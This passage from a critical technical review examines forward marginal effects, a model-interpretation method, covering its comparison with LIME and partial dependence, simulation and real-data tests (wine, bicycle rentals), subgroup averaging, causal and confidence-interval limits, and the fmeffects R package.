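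The equality does not hold for the function x². With observations at 0 and 2 and a step of 1, the FMEs are 1 and 5, so the AME is 3. The partial dependence curve is x² itself, which rises by 1 between 0 and 1 and by 5 between 2 and 3. An analyst who reads a unit effect off the curve gets a result that depends on the starting point they choose, whereas the AME averages the changes from each observation's own value.

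Scholbeck and colleagues state the condition for this theorem incorrectly. Their assumption (5) requires the prediction after a step to be the same whatever value the feature started from:

f(xᵢ + h) = f(x + h), for every observation i, every x and every h

Even f(x) = x fails this, since 0 + 1 is not 5 + 1. Taken literally, the assumption holds only for models that ignore the feature, whose effects are all zero. What the proof needs is that the *change* in prediction does not depend on the starting value:

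f(xᵢ + h, other features of i) − f(xᵢ, other features of i) = f(x + h, other features of i) − f(x, other features of i)

Every model that is linear in the changed features satisfies this, so the theorem as stated in words is true, and only the printed assumption needs correcting.

### FMEs and LIME

LIME also explains single predictions in terms of changes, because the coefficients of its local linear model are rates of change. Scholbeck and colleagues object that these rates describe the linear model rather than the black box, and that the linear model depends on settings with no obvious meaning. The most important setting is the kernel width, which controls how quickly a sampled point's weight falls with distance from the observation. They reproduce an example from Molnar in which the black-box prediction falls as the feature increases from 1.6. With a kernel width of 0.75 or 2, LIME reports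 no effect or a positive one. An FME also depends on a setting, the step, but a doctor can judge whether five years is a sensible change in age and can't judge whether a kernel width is sensible.

LIME also draws its points at random, whereas an FME with a fixed step is the same every time it is computed. *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, describes the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because nearby points get more weight. But Scholbeck and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zhou and others, who found that repeated runs on the same model and observation gave different explanations.

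This comparison is fair but limited, because LIME and FMEs serve somewhat different purposes. A user of LIME can start from a puzzling prediction without knowing which features matter, whereas a user of FMEs has to choose the features and the step sizes. Because an FME relies on only two predictions, any irregularity in the model at either point directly affects the result. LIME smooths out such irregularities by averaging over many points, which helps a user who wants the general trend but hinders one who wants to know what this model will predict.

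### How much of this is new

Forward differences have a long history, much of which Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge. Mize and others called them discrete changes in 2019 and developed tests for comparing them across models. In 2007, Gelman and Pardoe defined a "predictive effect", a forward difference in one feature divided by the step size. For the prediction function x², a step of 2 from x = 0.5 gives an FME of 6 and a predictive effect of 3. In sensitivity analysis, a similar quotient called the elementary effect dates from 1991.

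Scholbeck concedes in the dissertation that the FME is not completely new to interpretable machine learning, since it is a difference between two ICE values. He sees its contribution as naming and formalising a common use. He claims that the NLM is new, as is the conditional average marginal effect (cAME), which averages FMEs within subgroups.

Existing software supports this modest assessment. *Package 'marginaleffects'* (Arel-Bundock, 2026) documents a function, comparisons(), that works with over 100 classes of statistical and machine-learning models. If the user supplies a single number for a numerical feature, the function compares the prediction at the observed value with the prediction at that value plus the number, which gives an FME. It can also change several features at once. For categorical features, the user can request the econometric version or reproduce the FME version by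 supplying a pair of values for each observation. The package also offers several ways to compute standard errors, while the 2024 paper defines no standard error for a single FME.

Scholbeck calls marginaleffects the only viable alternative for computing FMEs in R, but notes that it lacks the NLM and the search for subgroups. *Slopes* also describes averaging within subgroups, using the name "conditional average marginal effects" for average slopes in groups that the analyst specifies, such as people with and without the cash incentive. The fmeffects package can instead find the groups itself, by training a decision tree on the FMEs.

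## Tests on simulated and real data, and averages within subgroups

An FME exactly describes a model that may itself be a poor description of the world. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore began with simulated data, where they knew the true effects because they had written the formula.

### Recovering known effects

Their main simulation is Friedman's regression problem, a common test case from 1991. It has ten features, all evenly spread between 0 and 1, and only five of them affect the outcome:

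y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

Scholbeck and colleagues generated 1,000 cases without noise and trained a support vector machine, a type of model that can fit smooth curves, on all ten features. They computed FMEs for steps of 0.1. According to the formula, such a step in x₄ adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the outcome.

| Feature | True average effect | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|
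| x₄ | 1 | 0.92 |
| x₅ | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| x₆ (irrelevant) | 0 | about 0 |

Both non-zero estimates are 8% too low. The data contain no noise, so the shortfall comes from the support vector machine, which fitted slopes that were slightly too flat.

For x₃, a step of 0.1 changes the outcome by 4x₃ − 1.8. The change rises from −1.8 at x₃ = 0 to +1.8 at x₃ = 0.9, and averages zero over that range. The estimated FMEs follow the same pattern, mostly negative below 0.5 and positive above. An analyst who saw only the average could mistake x₃ for an irrelevant feature like x₆.

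In a simpler simulation, the true function is x below zero and 5 sin(2x) from zero upwards, and the step is 2. At x = 1 the FME is −5.9, but a step of 1 would lower the function by 8.3. The non-linearity measure (NLM) is meant to detect such cases. When the group trained a support vector machine on noisy data from this function, its predictions curved even where the true function is straight, which affected the FMEs and NLMs.

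One reported result looks wrong. The group extended this function with a second feature, x₂, adding it in one version and multiplying by it in the other, and took steps in x₁ only. They write that x₂ affects the NLM in both versions, but their own formula rules this out. Adding a constant to every prediction along the step moves the curve, the secant and the mean by the same amount, so the squared errors don't change. Multiplying by a nonzero constant scales both squared errors by the same factor, which cancels.

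The Friedman test uses one data set and one type of model, with no noise and no competing method. Partial dependence curves would have given much the same answers for x₄ and x₅, because the true effects of both variables are linear. The test is a useful check that FMEs recover real effects when the model is good, but it gives no reason to prefer them to other methods.

### Steps that leave the data

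Extrapolation means predicting for feature values where the model had little or no training data. To show its danger, Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest to predict x² plus noise from a single feature x between −5 and 5, and computed FMEs for a step of 1.

From x = 4.9, the step should raise the prediction from about 24 to about 35. But a forest's prediction stays flat beyond its last threshold, here at roughly 25, so the FME is about 1 instead of 10.8. That value is correct for the forest but far too small for x². All observations above 4 have this problem to some extent.

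The group's remedy is to shorten the step or drop the affected observations. The fmeffects package can drop any observation that the step moves outside a feature's observed range. This check is off by default, according to Löwe and Scholbeck's manual, *Model-Agnostic Interpretations with Forward Marginal Effects*.

The check also misses unusual combinations. If an analyst changes the season of a hot July day to winter and leaves the temperature alone, each value is still within its observed range, although the training data may contain no winter day that hot. A stricter test, which Scholbeck and colleagues take from the statistician Giles Hooker, uses the ratio

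R = U / (U + P)

where P is the density of the training data at a point and U is the density of points scattered evenly over the feature space. A value above 0.5 indicates extrapolation. Since P is unknown, the analyst mixes artificial, evenly scattered points into the data and trains a classifier to tell them from the real ones. With many features, the artificial points leave most of the space empty and the classifier performs poorly.

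### Averaging within subgroups

Averages can hide opposite effects, so Scholbeck and colleagues propose the conditional average marginal effect (cAME), which is the mean FME within a subgroup. The analyst finds the subgroups by training a decision tree to predict the FMEs from the features. The tree divides the data into groups with similar FMEs.

In the model x₁ × x₂, a unit step in x₁ changes each prediction by x₂. For four observations with x₂ values of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the FMEs equal those values and average zero. A tree with one split would separate negative from positive x₂, giving cAMEs of −1.5 and 1.5.

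Because the tree splits on features, each group has a readable description. Scholbeck and colleagues want large, stable groups that are similar inside, differ from one another, and together cover every observation once. They acknowledge that these aims can conflict. Stability is the hardest to achieve, since a small change in the data can alter a tree's first split and therefore all the later ones. They use conditional inference trees, which split the data only where a statistical test finds a significant association.

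Bischl and his co-authors tested marginal effects on 4,898 Portuguese white wines, scored by tasters on a scale from 1 to 10. They trained a support vector machine to predict the score, raised each wine's pH by 0.3, and dropped wines that then fell outside the range of the data. The step is large, more than a quarter of the observed pH range.

| Wines | Average change in predicted score |
|---|---|
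| All | about 0 |
| Up to 11.4% alcohol | +0.12 |
| Above 11.4% alcohol | −0.39 |

About three quarters of the wines must be in the low-alcohol group for the averages to cancel. An analyst who saw only the overall average would have concluded that pH hardly affects the model's predictions.

The group repeated the search on 500 random subsamples, each containing 63.2% of the data, and got the same split every time. This is good evidence that the split is not an accident of the tree algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the split reflects something real about wine, because the subsamples overlap heavily and the group does not report retraining the support vector machine on each one. An earlier study gives some support. In 2015, Goldstein and others trained a small neural network on the same data and noticed a similar interaction in its ICE curves. The tree found the interaction automatically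 and also gave a threshold for it.

### Bicycle rentals in Washington

The *fmeffects* paper has a longer example with 731 days of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. In it, a random forest predicts daily rentals from the weather and the calendar.

| Change | Average effect on daily rentals | Days dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C warmer | +307 | 48 |
| Humidity 10 points lower | +108 | 1 |
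| Both | +414 | 49 |
| Both, and wind 5 mph slower | +538 | 117 |

The effect of warming varies widely from day to day. On one 8-degree day, five more degrees add 2,699 predicted rentals. A tree set to form two subgroups splits the days at about 16 degrees. Warming increases predicted rentals by an average of 728 on the cooler days and reduces them by 196 on the warmer ones. The standard deviation of the effects falls from 611 over all days to 437 and 355 within the groups.

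Based on these figures, the split accounts for a little over half of the variance in the effects. But the effects on the warmer days average −196 with a standard deviation of at least 355, so warming probably still raises predicted rentals on many of those days. A cAME is a better summary than the overall average, but it can still have the wrong sign for a particular day.

The 48 dropped days are the hottest in the data, because a five-degree rise can leave the observed range only on the hottest days. The figure of 307 therefore applies to a somewhat cooler set of days than the full two years. This also complicates comparisons between steps, because different steps exclude different days.

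The separate effects of temperature and humidity add up to 415, close to their joint effect of 414. Bischl and his co-authors conclude that the changes do not interact on average. Interactions on different days could still have opposite signs and cancel out, as the opposite effects of pH do in the wine data.

The mean NLM for the joint change is 0.36, so half the step would often not give half the effect. This figure is rough because, by default, the software computes each NLM from only four predictions, made at the start, one third, two thirds and end of the step. If the prediction changes in a single jump, as is typical of a tree, the NLM is 0.67 when the jump is anywhere in the middle third and about −0.90 when it is elsewhere. Users can request more points, but the computation then takes longer.

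### Why the effects are not causal

The *fmeffects* paper points out that temperature influences both humidity and people's decision to cycle, so an association between humidity and rentals need not be causal. The humidity result therefore doesn't mean that drier air would bring out 108 more cyclists. A rental company can still use the association to plan how many bicycles it needs if the model predicts well.

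Influences missing from the data are harder to deal with than temperature, which is one of the forest's features and which the FME holds fixed. Several hours of rain make the air more humid and keep cyclists at home, but the data describe a day's weather only as clear, misty or rainy. The forest's estimated effect of humidity may therefore include some of the effect of a long downpour.

The year feature is a clearer example. Switching a day from 2011 to 2012 adds 1,791 predicted rentals on average. The year presumably stands for the growth of the rental scheme, since the date itself doesn't make people cycle.

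The average effect of rain is −803 rentals. This average covers only the 710 days without rain, and including the 21 rainy days would change it to about −780. The small number of rainy days matters more than this difference, because the forest's training data contained only 21 examples of rain, and the FMEs apply what it learned from them to 710 other days, including days in seasons that may have had few or no rainy days in the data.

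### What the confidence intervals leave out

Scholbeck and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the cAME:

cAME ± t × (standard deviation of the group's FMEs) / √(number of observations in the group)

Here t is the usual value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.96 for a 95% interval in a large group. If we treat the 683 remaining bicycle days as one group, the interval for the effect of warming is 307 ± 46 rentals, or 261 to 353.

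This interval treats the forest as fixed, so it covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of days. Another two years of data would produce a different forest, whose average effect could easily lie outside the interval. The formula also assumes independent observations, which is doubtful for consecutive days.

The tree forms subgroups by choosing the split that best separates the FMEs, and the intervals are then computed from the same FMEs as if the groups had been fixed in advance. This selection tends to exaggerate the difference between groups and make the intervals too narrow. The 2024 paper lists uncertainty about the subgroups as a topic for future work.

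A known solution is to find the groups in one part of the data and estimate the averages in another. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, relies on this sample splitting for valid inference. Chiu's algorithm also starts from estimated individual effects and describes groups by rules such as "condition A and condition B, or condition C". Sample splitting alone would not account for the uncertainty in the model that produced the effects.

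Econometric standard errors usually include that uncertainty, because they are calculated from the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. Researchers sometimes do the same in machine learning. *A Unified Spatio-Temporal Inference Network for Car-Sharing Serial Prediction*, for example, derives the standard error of a marginal effect from the standard errors of the coefficients. A random forest has no coefficients, so the analyst would have to retrain it on many resampled data sets and recompute the average each time.

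Social scientists have a more demanding alternative. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) first defines a causal effect, then estimates how it varies between groups or contexts. One of its methods, double machine learning, uses flexible models for both the outcome and the treatment and corrects for errors in them, which allows valid confidence intervals. Interpreting the estimates as causal requires assumptions that an FME does not, including overlap, which means that comparable cases must exist with different values of the treatment. Overlap rules out much the same situations as the extrapolation check.

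### Use by other researchers

The people who developed the method ran all of these tests and chose the examples. The *fmeffects* paper says that FMEs help people without expertise in machine learning to understand a model, but it does not test this on users. A simple experiment could give doctors or planners either FMEs or partial dependence curves and compare how well each group predicts what the model will do.

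Independent applications of FMEs seem to be rare, if there are any. Other researchers have used a method similar to the cAME for causal effects. *Principal Stratification with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for Count-Valued Intermediate Variables* (2025) estimates how having children affects women's employment, fits a shallow tree to the estimated individual effects in each country, and averages the effects within the resulting subgroups. This supports grouping by effect in general, though not FMEs in particular.

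The method also seems not to be widely known. An FME for a classifier is a change in predicted probability, which is surely easy to interpret, yet *A note on two novel easy-to-interpret feature effect measures* proposes a relative risk and an odds ratio for black-box classifiers on the grounds that no easily interpreted effect measure was available in such a setting. It applies them to heart attack patients.

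The software began as the bachelor's thesis of Holger Löwe, who described an early version in *fme* (2022). The first public release followed in July 2023, and *The R Journal* published the paper on *fmeffects* in May 2025. Development appears to have stopped before the paper came out. The R Observatory, which tracks R packages, dates both the latest release and the last activity in the code repository to November 2024.

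The site's August 2026 data show about 48,900 downloads of fmeffects in a year, but download counts include automated installations, and only one other package depends on fmeffects. The package failed its automatic checks on two of 13 test systems, both running macOS, and its tests covered 14% of the code.

The software also does less than the theory allows. Löwe and Scholbeck state in the manual that a single FME can change either numerical or categorical features but not both, so users cannot change age and smoking status together.
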